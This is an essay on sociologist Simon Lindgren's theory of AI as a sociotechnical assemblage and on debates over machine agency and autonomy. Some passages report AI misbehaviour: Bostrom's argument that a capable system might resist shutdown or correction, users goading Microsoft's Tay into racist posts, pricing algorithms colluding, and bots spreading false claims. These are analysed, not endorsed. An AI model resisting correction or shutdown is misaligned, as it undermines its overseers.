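# Simon Lindgren's view of AI as a sociotechnical assemblage

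## Lindgren's work and the theories behind it

Simon Lindgren is a professor of sociology at Umeå University in Sweden who writes about the politics of digital technology. He argues that researchers should study artificial intelligence (AI) as a sociotechnical assemblage, meaning a changing combination of people, machines, data, firms, laws and ideas whose effects come from the connections between them. "Sociotechnical" here means that the social and technical parts can't be understood separately. In his published work, Lindgren argues mainly against the common view of AI as a self-standing technology that arrives and changes society. His view also contrasts with another common one, that AI is an independent agent with its own purposes. He writes mainly about power, ideology and capitalism, and little about the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems.

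Lindgren directs DIGSUM, an interdisciplinary centre at Umeå University for research on the social dimensions of digital technology. On his university profile page, *Simon Lindgren*, he describes his research as about politics, power and resistance where society and digital technologies meet. He studies social movements, opinions and identities, and combines close analysis of language with computational analysis of texts and social networks. His work on AI is part of this longer-running research.

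### The main texts on AI

In 2020, Lindgren and Jonny Holmström introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Digital Social Research* with *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest of Lindgren's main texts on AI. They complained that the people who study AI are still mostly the people who build it, so research questions come from the technology and seldom from its social setting. They proposed four "building blocks" for a social science of AI: studying humans and machines together in context, treating AI agents as social actors, examining how people give AI meaning through talk, hopes and fears, and reflecting on how data and algorithms affect social science's own methods.

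The *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, which Lindgren edited alone, appeared three years later. According to Jürgen Rudolph's 2024 book review, it has 940 pages and 76 chapters by 127 authors. Its seven parts cover topics including conceptual debates, political economy, bias, activism and the uses of automation. Lindgren wrote the introduction and co-wrote another chapter with the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. Rudolph recommends the book warmly but notes that 123 of its authors work in Western countries and that its index lists ChatGPT only once. Most of the book therefore concerns AI before chatbots became a mass product.

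Lindgren (2023) set out his own position at length in *Critical Theory of AI*, a book published in October 2023 that library catalogues date to 2024. Its eight chapters are "AI and critical theory", "AI assemblage", "Ideology behind AI", "Ideology within AI", "Social machines", "AI at work", "AI subjects" and "AI in the loop".

Later publications extend parts of the argument. In 2024 Lindgren, Petter Ericson and Roel Dobbe surveyed critical research on AI and found, according to Lindgren's post announcing the article, that it deals more with race and gender than with class and capitalism. That year Lindgren and the media scholar Anne Kaun also proposed the term "programmable politics" for political life influenced by platforms, algorithms and AI. The third edition of his textbook *Digital Media and Society*, published in 2025, added material on generative AI. The 2023 book still appears to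 be the fullest statement of the assemblage view.

### Technological determinism

Lindgren combines theories from science and technology studies (STS) with critical theory. Scholars in both fields tend to reject technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. A determinist about AI would assume that ever more capable systems will arrive, and ask only how schools, employers and governments should adjust.

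Lindgren and Holmström find this habit in the dominant ways of framing AI, which treat it as "a shaper of society". They propose "mutual shaping" instead, in which social conditions influence how people design and use AI, and AI influences social conditions, often in ways its makers did not foresee. Other scholars hold similar views, including Mühlhoff (2025), who uses mutual shaping to argue against what he calls "naive technological determinism".

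In the 2023 book, Lindgren connects the point to economics. He writes that technology is "not an autonomous force" and that one has to understand it in relation to political economy, in a passage quoted in the review *Algorithmic capitalism* (2023). The reviewer infers that when someone announces that technological development will have certain effects, the announcement itself strengthens some people at the expense of others. For example, an employer who blames job cuts on AI makes a management decision look like something no one chose.

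This claim is about technology as a whole, not about whether a particular machine can carry out a task without human direction.

### Science and technology studies

STS is the study of how societies shape science and technology and are shaped by them. STS researchers who work on the "social shaping of technology" ask why artefacts take the forms they do. Technical requirements usually leave room for several designs, so other factors must determine the choice. Bijker and Law, two scholars in this tradition, point to professional, political and economic factors, which most people never think about when they use a saucepan or cross a bridge.

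The shaping continues once a product is on the market. Lindgren and Holmström borrow Wiebe Bijker's idea of an interpretive "frame", the assumptions, expectations, images and stories through which a group makes sense of a device. Frames matter in practice. Managers who expect a language model to replace staff will probably install it differently from managers who expect it to assist them, so the same software will have different effects on the workplace.

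Lindgren and Holmström open their article with a famous example from the political theorist Langdon Winner to show that technologies are political. In the early to mid 20th century, the master builder Robert Moses put overpasses across the parkways around New York. Winner reported in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, and that Moses had deliberately specified low bridges to achieve a social effect. In Lindgren and Holmström's account, the design discouraged buses, so white car owners from the upper and middle classes could drive out for recreation, but poor people and racial minorities, who depended on public transport, could not. They report an analysis that attributed the design to Moses's racial prejudice and class bias.

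Historians have since disputed this. Winner's source was Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro's account rests on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges and measured them. Joerges argues that parkways across the United States already barred buses and trucks, so taller bridges would have cost more without letting any buses through. Black New Yorkers could also reach the beaches by railway and ordinary roads. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist". Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, also rejects the story. He told the *Washington Post* (excerpted by History News Network as *Fact Check*) that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had said their height was due to cost.

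The best evidence on the other side comes from Campanella (2017), a former doubter. *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* compares the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had told the truth. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* quotes a reply from another historian, Peter Shulman. He pointed out that a modern bus is about 118 inches tall and could hardly pass safely even on the parkway with the most clearance in Campanella's comparison, about 123 inches. Shulman admitted that he did not know how tall buses were in the 1920s.

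Campanella's figures count against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing unusual, but they cannot show why Moses built the bridges low. Shapiro is the only direct witness to his intention, which remains unproven. Lindgren and Holmström mention none of this, although one of the works they cite for the story is Woolgar and Cooper (1999), *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, whose subtitle places Moses's bridges among "urban legends".

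The damage to their argument is limited, however. If Joerges is right, a traffic rule kept buses off the parkways, and the price of a car or a ticket kept many poor families away from the beach. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families elsewhere. This version arguably suits Lindgren better than Winner's does, because the exclusion comes from a combination of roads, rules, prices and incomes rather than from one man building his prejudice into the bridges.

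The French sociologist Bruno Latour had already moved toward this view. In Joerges's account, Latour accepts that things have power but says it lies in their associations with other things and people. For example, a low bridge blocks luxury coaches as well as city buses, so which people it keeps out depends on who travels by bus.

Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed actor-network theory (ANT), an approach within STS that describes humans and non-humans in the same terms, as participants in networks of action. One of Latour's examples, which Brey (2005) retells, is the hotel key with a heavy weight attached. The hotel wants guests to leave their keys at reception when they go out, and the weight makes the key a nuisance to carry, which partly replaces asking each guest in person. A researcher using ANT would count the weight as a participant, alongside the manager and the guest, because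 it changes how the guest behaves. Lindgren and Holmström apply this reasoning to AI. They count something as a social actor if it affects what others do, even if it has no intentions.

### Critical theory and the complaint about ethics

An ANT-style description can show everything that takes part in an outcome without showing who gains from it. To examine who gains, Lindgren turns to critical theory, social theory that analyses domination in order to help end it. The name comes from the Frankfurt School, a group of mostly German thinkers who began this work between the world wars. Rudolph traces the handbook's approach to one of them, Max Horkheimer, who wanted radical analysis of existing social and economic conditions to serve human emancipation. Another, Herbert Marcuse, held that domination extends itself "not only through technology but as technology". On this account, people in power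 use machines as tools and also gain legitimacy from technology itself.

Lindgren also draws on later French theory. He takes from Michel Foucault the idea that power and accepted knowledge support each other, and from Louis Althusser the idea that ideology turns individuals into particular kinds of subject by addressing them in a certain way. *Algorithmic capitalism* quotes his view that the technology industry, for all its talk of disruption, "has always tended to serve existing power relations". The reviewer's examples of what is at stake include underpaid workers in the global South who provide feedback to image recognition programs, and platform companies that break jobs into separate tasks for couriers and drivers.

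This explains Lindgren's complaint about the usual vocabulary of AI ethics. According to the publisher's summary of his book, social analysis of AI risks being reduced to questions of "ethics", "responsibility" and "fairness". The summary describes these questions as important but says they should not be approached from an "AI first" perspective. In 2020, Lindgren and Holmström had already called for research that goes well beyond usability, fairness and responsibility.

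If a welfare authority uses software to score applicants, an engineer concerned with fairness might check whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another, and then correct it. That is worth doing, but it takes the scoring for granted. A critical theorist would also ask why the authority wants to score applicants at all, which company profits, and what an applicant can do about a bad score. According to Rudolph's summary, Ana Pop Stefanija makes a related demand in a chapter of the handbook, that people should decide whether AI belongs in a decision before they look to it for an answer, and should keep the power to reject what it produces.

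The complaint is not a rejection of ethics. Dignum, who wrote a handbook chapter with Lindgren, is a professor of responsible AI. Resseguier, another contributor to the handbook, defends the lasting value of ideals such as dignity and fairness. Lindgren's own remedy is also an ethical theory. He borrows the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in a practical discussion. For AI, this would mean that the people who live with an algorithmic system help settle the moral rules behind it.

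*Algorithmic capitalism*, an otherwise admiring review of the book, argues that this remedy fits badly with the rest. Habermas trusts reasonable discussion to arrive at a shared truth, whereas the post-structuralist thinkers on whom Lindgren relies, including Foucault, do not believe in reason of that kind. The review finds a similar split in the book's use of "ideology". Sometimes the word means the values that circulate together with knowledge and power, and sometimes it means false consciousness, the Marxist idea that people are deceived about their own situation. The difference matters because calling a belief about AI ideological in the Marxist sense implies that it misleads people. In Foucault's sense, the belief could still be true, and a critic would need separate evidence to show otherwise.

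### The picture in much AI risk writing

Many writers on AI risk start from a very different picture, in which an AI system is an agent that takes in information, predicts what its possible actions would bring about, and selects those that best serve its goal. Nick Bostrom gives a well-known version in his book *Superintelligence*, which Lindgren and Holmström cite only in passing. He argues that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, because both are useful for almost any goal. If its makers had specified the goal slightly wrongly, it might resist correction. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious. People who make this argument need not be technological determinists, and many of them want governments and companies to decide differently about how, or whether, to build such systems.

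## What Lindgren means by an AI assemblage

In chapter 2 of *Critical Theory of AI* (the bookseller Schweitzer Fachinformationen has put the opening online), Lindgren suggests that "we conceive of AI as assemblage", which is much larger than a single system pursuing a goal. He lists hardware, algorithms and software as components, along with "humans, ideas, governments, politics, cities, and so on". Elsewhere in the chapter he mentions big business, scientific practice and people's visions of the future. On this account, the social and political settings in which people use AI define it more than its source code does.

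Lindgren offers this as a working definition and says he is not joining the debate over what AI truly is. "Definitions are tools", he writes, and different jobs need different ones. When he needs a general definition, he accepts the idea behind the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the simulation of human intelligence in computers. But he also writes that the computer science definition is "not useful for analysing the social reality of AI", which is harder to accept. A sociologist who wants to explain why a hospital stopped using a diagnostic program may well need to know what the program could and couldn't do. Lindgren's own definition allows for that question, since his list includes algorithms and software.

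Before Lindgren, Kitchin (2014) used the word in a similar way in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, placing algorithms within "socio-technical assemblages" that include finance, politics, legal codes, infrastructures, institutions and personal relations. Lindgren ties the idea more closely to critical theory and asks which "processes of power and subordination" AI sets in motion.

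### Where the concept comes from

"Assemblage" is the usual English translation of *agencement*, a term from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Lindgren takes from them a way of thinking about "multiplicities rather than things". In their account, an assemblage has two sides. "Content" consists of bodies, machines and practices that act on each other. "Expression" consists of statements, which can change a person's status without physically affecting them, as when a verdict turns a defendant into a convict. Lindgren finds both sides in AI. It consists of computers, people and businesses, and talk about it affects which futures people can imagine. He cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on secret scoring models that affect people when they apply to college, borrow money or look for a job.

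The philosopher Manuel DeLanda turned these ideas into a more orderly theory. Lindgren prefers this version for its "analytical edge", although he notes that some followers of Deleuze dislike it. DeLanda holds that society consists of assemblages of many sizes, which can contain one another and interact directly. This lets Lindgren treat AI as one assemblage among others, including those of the economy, culture and social class.

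Lindgren's other two sources appear in Ove Christensen's review, *Algorithmic capitalism*. Bruno Latour observed that a gunman is more than a gun plus a man, because the combination can do things neither could do alone. Michel Foucault used the word "apparatus" (*dispositif* in French) for the laws, institutions, buildings, moral ideas and sciences through which a society organises power. Foucault's term adds the question of who benefits from a combination, which is missing from Latour's example. On page 86 of the book, Lindgren describes AI and humans as interconnected in a broader "machinery", which is the social itself.

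The sources aren't fully consistent. DeLanda describes loosely joined parts that can be separated, whereas Christensen calls the apparatus a "heterogeneous totality", which sounds much more tightly bound.

### Tools, systems and wholes

Lindgren opens his chapter with a remark by Deleuze and Guattari against considering tools in isolation. The remark is relevant to AI because people often think of it as a ready-made tool that they can choose to use or leave alone. The same hammer can be part of a carpenter's work or a burglar's, and no one could tell which from a description of the hammer alone.

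Lindgren quotes with approval the business researcher Ana Canhoto, who says AI is "a system, not a technology", made of several technological components. Her description leaves people out, while Lindgren includes the designers, the users and the people who never touch the software but whose loan or job depends on it.

In DeLanda's theory, the parts of an assemblage, however many there are, are linked by "relations of exteriority", which leave them separable. People can take a component out of one assemblage and put it into another, where it will interact differently, according to a passage by DeLanda quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Interactive Measurements, and Assemblage Theory*, a talk by an engineering professor who works on control theory. An organ, by contrast, is what it is only because of its place in the body, so the theory rules out thinking of AI as a single whole, like an organism.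 The speaker adds that many feedback loops working together can create the illusion of such a seamless whole, and therefore warns against speaking of "the artificial intelligence", as if it were one thing.

### A chatbot's answer

The following example does not come from Lindgren. An employee at an insurance company asks a chatbot whether a customer's home policy covers water damage from a pipe. The chatbot's answer is no, and the insurer rejects the claim.

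Several earlier decisions shaped the chatbot's answer. The developers trained the underlying model on text that included more insurance policies and forum posts about slow leaks, which insurers often exclude, than about sudden bursts, which they often cover. In *Algorithm*, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie calls this kind of mismatch between the training data and the cases a system later handles the most common problem in algorithm design. The developers then paid people to compare pairs of answers. These raters tended to prefer short, confident replies to ones that advised the user to check the contract, and further training made the model produce more of what they liked. A product team decided that the chatbot would answer without looking up the customer's own policy, because looking it up costs more and takes longer.

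The aims of two companies shape these choices. The AI company wants the insurer to renew its subscription, so it advertises the minutes saved on each claim. The insurer wants to handle more claims with fewer staff. The employee, in a hurry, types "leaking pipe", although the pipe burst. Nobody else reads the answer before the rejection letter goes out, and the customer has 30 days to appeal in writing.

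Suppose an adviser at a consumer charity types the same question into the same chatbot and gets the same wrong answer. The adviser reads the policy before replying, notices the mistake and helps the customer to claim. The model is the same, but its connections and its effect have changed. This illustrates DeLanda's point that people can detach a part and plug it in elsewhere. The model still matters, because with a better one the chatbot might have asked whether the pipe had burst, and the customer would then have been protected from the mistake in both cases.

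Treating "the company" in such a story as a single actor is also a simplification. In *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2019) discusses the anthropologist Nick Seaver's warning about outsiders who attribute a single voice and agency to corporations of hundreds or thousands of people. The AI company's sales staff may have promised speed while its safety staff argued for looking up the policy. A researcher who interviewed only one group would get a misleading picture of what "the company" wanted.

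### The people inside the system

In *How do we visualise an assemblage?*, Carrigan reports that Lindgren discusses the hidden people behind AI systems on pages 37 and 38. Lindgren quotes Gillespie's worry that people drop out of view, although they debate the models, clean the data and tune the settings at every point. He also quotes Seaver, who described algorithmic systems as huge connected networks with "hundreds of hands reaching into them", not small self-contained boxes. Carrigan found this image so evocative and disturbing that he had ChatGPT draw it.

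In his own essay, Gillespie applies this worry to the word "algorithm". Engineers use it to mean a series of steps, while journalists and sociologists often use it as shorthand for the steps and everything around them, including the goal, the training data, the hardware and the people. He sees some advantages in the shorthand. A reporter can question the effects of Facebook's algorithm without knowing how its parts fit together, and the possessive makes clear whose it is. But it also makes it easier for a company to blame "the algorithm" for a bad result, as if no one there had chosen its goal or adjusted its settings.

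People can use the term "AI" in the same way. The insurer in the example could tell the customer that "the AI" rejected the claim. Lindgren's definition is useful here because it gives the customer's lawyer other things to examine, starting with the decision to have nobody check the answer. But the word "assemblage" could also become an excuse, because if hundreds of hands contributed to a result, each person can blame the others. Seaver advised examining the logic that guides the hands, which takes more than identifying who contributed. In the insurer's case, it would mean finding out who set the target for claims per employee and who had the authority to add a second reader.

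### How capitalism enters

That logic is often commercial, and Lindgren includes this in his account from the start. He borrows the phrase "ubiquitous apparatus" from Shoshana Zuboff, who uses it for the means by which companies turn human experience into data in what she calls surveillance capitalism. Companies and their interests are therefore components of AI, and the wider economy is another assemblage that AI interacts with.

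Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren argue in *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* that AI "as currently constituted" is "inherently tied to digital capitalism", because both the technology and the data it runs on function mainly as commodities. They point to the few, mostly American companies that dominate AI research and to the software that manages workers in Amazon's warehouses.

In their 2024 study, they examined how far other critical researchers share this interest. They searched the Scopus database of academic publications for works that combined AI terms with words such as "feminism", "racism", "capitalism" and "Marx". The search returned 1,212 items in June 2023. They removed those that were irrelevant, unobtainable or not in English, which left 300 articles containing about 2.6 million words. A program then represented each article's wording as a list of 300 numbers and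 sorted similar articles into six clusters. Two of these clusters, containing 95 articles in total, centred on capital, labour, power and surveillance.

On average, each of the 95 articles used "capital" about 23 times and "capitalism" or "capitalist" 16 times, compared with 6 and fewer than 4 times in the other articles. "Bias" was more common in the other articles, with 14 uses per article compared with 3, and "fairness" was about five times as common there. Words about gender and race were spread more widely. Ericson and colleagues conclude that research on class and capitalism risks becoming a silo. They also criticise this research because much of it applies Marxist theory to AI and may lack empirical grounding.

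Some of the contrast follows from the method. The program grouped the articles by vocabulary, so Ericson and colleagues acknowledge that large differences in vocabulary between the groups were to be expected. The evidence about class is weaker than the evidence about capitalism. The word "class" appeared only 1.2 times per article inside the group and 0.7 times outside it, and in machine learning a "class" is often a category into which a program sorts things. A safer finding is that the other 205 articles used "bias" and "gender" at least twice as often as "capital".

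Lindgren's list of components ends with "and so on", so a researcher could describe the insurer's chatbot as an assemblage, include the raters, the employee and the customer, and never mention either company's profits. The definition allows an analysis of capitalism but doesn't require one, so Lindgren needs critical theory to explain why researchers should include it.

### One vast thing?

An open-ended list creates another difficulty. In *The misuse of the concept of assemblage within digital social science*, Carrigan complains that many researchers use the word for the kind of whole it was meant to replace. He gives the example of an iPhone, whose battery has an internal relation to the phone because it can only be reused in another iPhone. AirPods have an external relation to the phone because they also work with other devices. An assemblage must have at least some external relations.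 Carrigan argues that researchers who forget this link many different things together, call the result "AI" and end up with a "vast and impenetrable juggernaut" that people can only submit to or reject entirely. He suspects this is why some critics find generative AI uniquely obscene, whereas he considers using it morally much like using YouTube or Uber.

The post does not name Lindgren. Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022) might be a better fit. According to Ericson and colleagues, the book holds that the whole AI project is tainted and that any tactic that slows or sabotages the use of AI is valid.

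Still, some of Lindgren's sentences are open to the charge. In the sample published by Schweitzer Fachinformationen, he writes that we cannot see the people affected by AI "as separate from AI either". Read literally, this makes a person's relation to AI internal, like the battery's. But the customer with the burst pipe has a home, a family and a bank account that have little to do with the chatbot, and could buy the next policy from an insurer that doesn't use one. The phrase "ubiquitous apparatus" also suggests something that is everywhere and has nothing outside it.

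The theory Lindgren adopts counts against the charge. If AI is one assemblage that interacts with many others, it can't be the whole of society, and if its parts can move, people can rearrange it. Christensen likewise reports that critical theorists insist things could be different and that there is room for political action. The charge therefore applies to some of Lindgren's wording more than to his position. He could answer it by dropping the claim that people aren't separate from AI and saying only that AI always affects them once it enters their lives.

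Case studies offer a more practical reply. In *Cultures of Artificial Intelligence*, Bareither (2024) uses DeLanda's idea of external relations to study small assemblages as well as large ones. One of his cases is a system from the USC Shoah Foundation that lets museum visitors hold "conversations" with Holocaust survivors on a screen. The foundation filmed survivors answering about 1,000 questions, and software picks the recording that best matches what a visitor asks. Because the software can play only these recordings, the foundation gives students and teachers a handout with suitable questions, such as "How were you liberated?" Visitors learn to ask questions the software can answer, which slightly changes how people remember the Holocaust.

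Bareither says which parts are connected, how, and with what result, as Carrigan asks, without invoking a juggernaut. He also accepts that the limits of an assemblage depend on the researcher's perspective. This is a drawback, because one researcher could include the AI company's investors in the assemblage around the insurer's chatbot, another could stop at the claims department, and they might blame different people for the rejected claim. They couldn't settle who is right by theory alone. They would have to compare cases, for instance by checking whether insurers that use the same chatbot but have a second reader reject fewer valid claims.

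### Foucault, Habermas and ideology

Christensen's objections concern the critical theory that Lindgren adds to the assemblage. One is that Lindgren uses Foucault to analyse AI but takes his remedy from Habermas, who trusted reasonable discussion far more than Foucault did.

The best reply is probably that Lindgren uses Foucault and Habermas for different purposes. Foucault helps explain how a scoring system gains authority over people. Habermas supplies a test, which is whether everyone affected approves of the rules behind it. One can use that test without believing that discussion always leads to truth. Foucault's followers would answer that power also affects the discussion. Customers who have had many claims rejected may no longer expect anything better, and might approve a rule that harms them. That is a good reason to examine who sets the agenda and who has access to the facts, but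 it doesn't show that leaving the customers out would be fairer. Lindgren would still have to explain why their approval matters morally, and he can't do that by describing power relations.

Habermas's test also depends on the answer to Carrigan, because it requires people who can step back from a system and refuse it. That would make little sense if people were not separate from AI. Lindgren therefore needs DeLanda's external relations for his remedy as well as his definition.

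Some philosophers see ethics and critical theory as closer than that. One is Rosalie Waelen, who wrote a chapter of Lindgren's handbook and reviewed his book for the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. The publication list in the University of Bonn's *Dr Rosalie Waelen* (2025) also includes a 2022 article, "Why AI ethics is a critical theory". If that title is right, a critical theorist can end with an ethical principle without abandoning critical theory.

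Christensen also objects that "ideology" sometimes means values that circulate with power and sometimes means false belief. Lindgren adds to the confusion by quoting Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, who say that AI itself is best understood as an ideology. A reader can resolve much of this by assuming the neutral meaning and asking for evidence whenever Lindgren implies that a belief is false. Sometimes the evidence is easy to find. If an insurer says that technology forced it to cut its claims staff, but a competitor with the same chatbot kept its staff, the insurer's statement is at least doubtful. But the belief that AI will soon outperform most professionals may serve the interests of the companies that sell AI and still be true, and only evidence about the systems can settle the question.

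## How machines can have agency without being autonomous

In their 2020 article, Lindgren and Holmström want researchers to see technological and human actors as social actors "on equal terms", yet they call AI systems "human-dependent rather than completely autonomous". These claims are compatible because "actor" has a technical meaning here, much weaker than the everyday one. Whether AI systems lack autonomy depends on what "autonomous" means, which Lindgren and Holmström don't define.

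### Agency and delegation

In everyday speech an agent is someone who acts on purpose, but in ANT it is anything that makes a difference to what others do, such as the weighted hotel key. Timaite and Castelle explain in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that Latour complained that if only people with intentions could act, sociology would have to leave out hammers, door closers and cats.

"On equal terms" is therefore a rule about method, and doesn't imply that actors have equal influence, rights or blame. The sociologist Francis Lee writes in *Reassembling Agency* (2025) that under ANT, researchers shouldn't decide in advance which kinds of actor will matter, but that this doesn't mean all actors are the same. Someone studying why a hospital ward runs late would look at both the nurses and the scheduling program, and might find that the program explains very little.

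The ANT concept that Lindgren and Holmström find most useful for AI is delegation, Latour's word for handing tasks to artefacts. For example, a building's owner could employ a porter to shut the door behind visitors, but a spring does this more cheaply. Latour stresses that people delegate "values, duties, and ethics" to things as well as physical force. The spring carries out the owner's wish for a warm lobby, but if it is too stiff, it also makes the door hard to open for children and frail visitors, whom the owner never meant to keep out. Lindgren and Holmström quote Michel Callon and John Law, who write that non-humans "push action in unexpected directions". The spring has agency in this ANT sense, though nobody would call it autonomous.

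Delegation to AI can be more complicated. In *And say the AI responded?*, Dahlin (2023) describes fieldwork with hospital staff who use the CyberKnife, a robotic system that treats tumours with beams of radiation. A medical physicist, whom Dahlin calls John, tells the planning software what he wants and which tissue to spare. The software can direct beams from 120 positions around the patient, and it calculates the angle, shape and dose of each one. Sometimes its plan would send radiation through tissue that John wants to protect. He can't work out a new plan by himself, so he gives the software a copy of the tumour with the difficult area cut off, and it calculates again. John has delegated the calculation, and the software has changed how he works, but he and his colleagues still set the purpose of the treatment.

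### The argument against complete autonomy

Lindgren and Holmström's reasons for denying that AI is completely autonomous take up only a few sentences. As an argument, they look like this:

1. People create AI systems, and so encode human intentions and social values in them.
2. The behaviour of AI systems can change in response to the people they interact with.
3. Therefore AI systems depend on humans and are not completely autonomous.

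Both premises are plausible. A lender's idea of a good customer is part of any credit-scoring program the lender commissions. Users can also influence how a machine behaves. Lindgren and Holmström cite a work about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages.

But Tay also shows that the premises can be in tension. Tay departed from its makers' intentions because it depended on its users. A system can therefore depend on humans without any particular human controlling it.

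The word "encode" also fits machine learning poorly, because it implies that makers get what they intended. That is roughly true of programmers who write explicit rules, but developers who use machine learning choose the data and a measure of success, and then have to find out what the system has learned. In a vignette Lee based on several interviews, a computer scientist describes an image recognition system for detecting depression in mothers' faces. The system distinguished emotional expressions, as intended, but it also grouped the data by face, a pattern the scientist had not told it to look for.

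The word "completely" makes the conclusion easy to accept. A system could depend on people for its existence, data and electricity and still run for weeks without instructions.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Lindgren uses the phrase "not an autonomous force" to reject the autonomy of technology, the idea that technology as a whole is a force independent of society. According to *Algorithmic capitalism*, he still holds that technologies have agency and influence their contexts. The premises from 2020 support his rejection of autonomy well. If people's intentions go into every system, and users continue to affect it afterwards, technology doesn't develop by a logic of its own. A determinist might answer that competition forces companies to build ever more capable systems. But competition is a social arrangement too, and governments can change its rules.

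Operational autonomy is a system's ability to carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Agentic AI, as *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* describes it, has this kind of autonomy because it works independently of immediate human directions, but within limits that people set. Operational autonomy comes in degrees. Dahlin reports an engineers' scale for surgical robots on which the CyberKnife is one level below the top. A robot at that level can carry out a complete procedure from a human-approved plan, even if a person fails to respond properly when asked to intervene. A robot at the top level, which no surgical system had reached, would succeed where the best human operator would fail.

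Lindgren and Holmström's premises don't count against operational autonomy. Both are true of the CyberKnife, since engineers built it for a human purpose and staff correct it when it goes wrong, but it can still deliver a treatment without step-by-step direction. Lindgren and Holmström probably don't mean to deny this, since they refer to "autonomous design tools" when they introduce a study of video game development.

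A system has goal autonomy when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not choose. The premise about encoded intentions seems most relevant to goal autonomy, but it only shows where a system's aims came from, not that what the system has learned to do still serves those aims.

Pricing software can act in unexpected ways without having goal autonomy. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) gives the example of algorithms in Germany's petrol market and in online retail that learned to keep prices high together, although nobody had told them to collude. The sellers chose the aim of profit but not the method. This isn't goal autonomy, because collusion made money for the sellers. It would be if the software kept prices high after the sellers had reset it to win customers with low ones. We need experiments to find out whether any system behaves like that, because knowing that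 people built it doesn't settle the question.

### The comparison with a child

A child also satisfies both premises. Parents and teachers try to pass on their intentions and values, and children behave differently depending on whom they are with. At 25 the same person may have given up the family's religion, moved abroad and taken a job the parents dislike. Most people would call that person autonomous. So being formed by others and responding to them doesn't rule out having aims of one's own. Lindgren and Holmström come close to saying this themselves when they write that both humans and machines have agency, and that both are in a sense "programmed" by social structures.

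They could accept the comparison and say that nobody is completely autonomous, as Dahlin does. She writes that no being is self-made, and ends by calling the CyberKnife "symbionomous", like the rest of us. This position is consistent, but if "not completely autonomous" is true of everyone, it no longer distinguishes machines from people. It is also little help in predicting how a machine will behave, because people who depend on others often defy them.

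A more promising answer is that software differs from a child in relevant ways. An insurer buys a chatbot to handle claims, whereas most parents don't raise a daughter to perform one task. A company can copy, retrain or delete a model. A child also has needs, such as food and companionship, that the parents didn't choose. These differences are good reasons to expect most software to have less goal autonomy than a grown-up child.

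However, these reasons concern design and control, which vary from one system to another, and they aren't the reasons Lindgren and Holmström give. If a company couldn't tell what its model had learned, or couldn't withdraw it because hundreds of other businesses relied on it, the company would have less control than this answer assumes. The comparison shows only that the human origin of AI systems doesn't prevent them from developing aims of their own, not that they will.

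### Political bots

Lindgren returned to non-human agency in 2024, in work with Anne Kaun on "programmable politics". They argue that technologies once served mainly as channels for politics but have become political actors, and that humans and non-humans now share political agency. One of their main examples is the political bot, a social media account that is wholly or partly automated.

In July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. False posts claimed that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, and riots followed in several towns. Lindgren and Kaun argue that bots helped spread the claim and inflame tensions. It is hard to know how much the bots added, because people with large followings also posted the claim.

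In a typical operation of this kind, a person who wants to stir up hostility, or to earn money from the attention, sets up accounts that post and repost automatically. The platform's ranking software, which the company designed to hold users' interest, then shows more people the posts that attract the most reactions. Some of those people believe the posts and share them.

The bot is an actor in the ANT sense, since it affects what people see and some of what they do. It has some operational autonomy, because it can post thousands of times without anyone approving each message, but no goal autonomy, because its operator chose the aim. Even if the operator wanted only advertising income and never expected a riot, the bot was doing what it was set up to do.

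Kaun and Lindgren add that platforms can be programmed from below as well as from above. During the war in Gaza in spring 2024, TikTok and Instagram users circulated lists of influencers who had not spoken out about it and urged others to block them, which would reduce the influencers' visibility and income. These users had not written or bought the ranking software, but they knew enough about it to use it for their own purpose. The software is "human-dependent" in this case too, but the term doesn't specify which humans it depends on, which is the more important question for Lindgren's critical theory.

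Bots suit Lindgren's view because their aims are easy to trace to a person. That also makes them weak evidence about systems whose aims are harder to trace.

### Whether to speak of machine agency at all

Even the handbook Lindgren edited contains support for dropping the words "agency" and "autonomy" when writing about machines. One reason is that a sentence such as "AI helped to fight the pandemic" makes AI the subject and leaves out the researchers, funders and doctors who used it. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, also objects to describing AI systems as autonomous agents, because readers may think that the systems interact with people much as other people would. Mühlhoff shares Lindgren's interest in assemblages but calls the assemblage perspective "not an alternative ontology but an ethical stance". On that reading, the perspective offers reasons for choosing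 one vocabulary over another but can't provide evidence about how independently a machine works.

Timaite and Castelle criticize ANT itself, which they think fails to address power and accountability. Like Gillespie, they worry that companies will shift blame onto their products. They propose treating agency as a status that people grant in particular social situations, and they consider it nonsense to say that an AI model's agency is "increasing".

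Lindgren can answer part of this, since he uses critical theory to raise the questions about power that ANT leaves out. Timaite and Castelle are also right that people disagree about whether a given chatbot counts as an agent. But operational autonomy is more than a matter of opinion, because engineers can test whether a robot completes a procedure when nobody answers its request for help, and they can compare this year's model with last year's.

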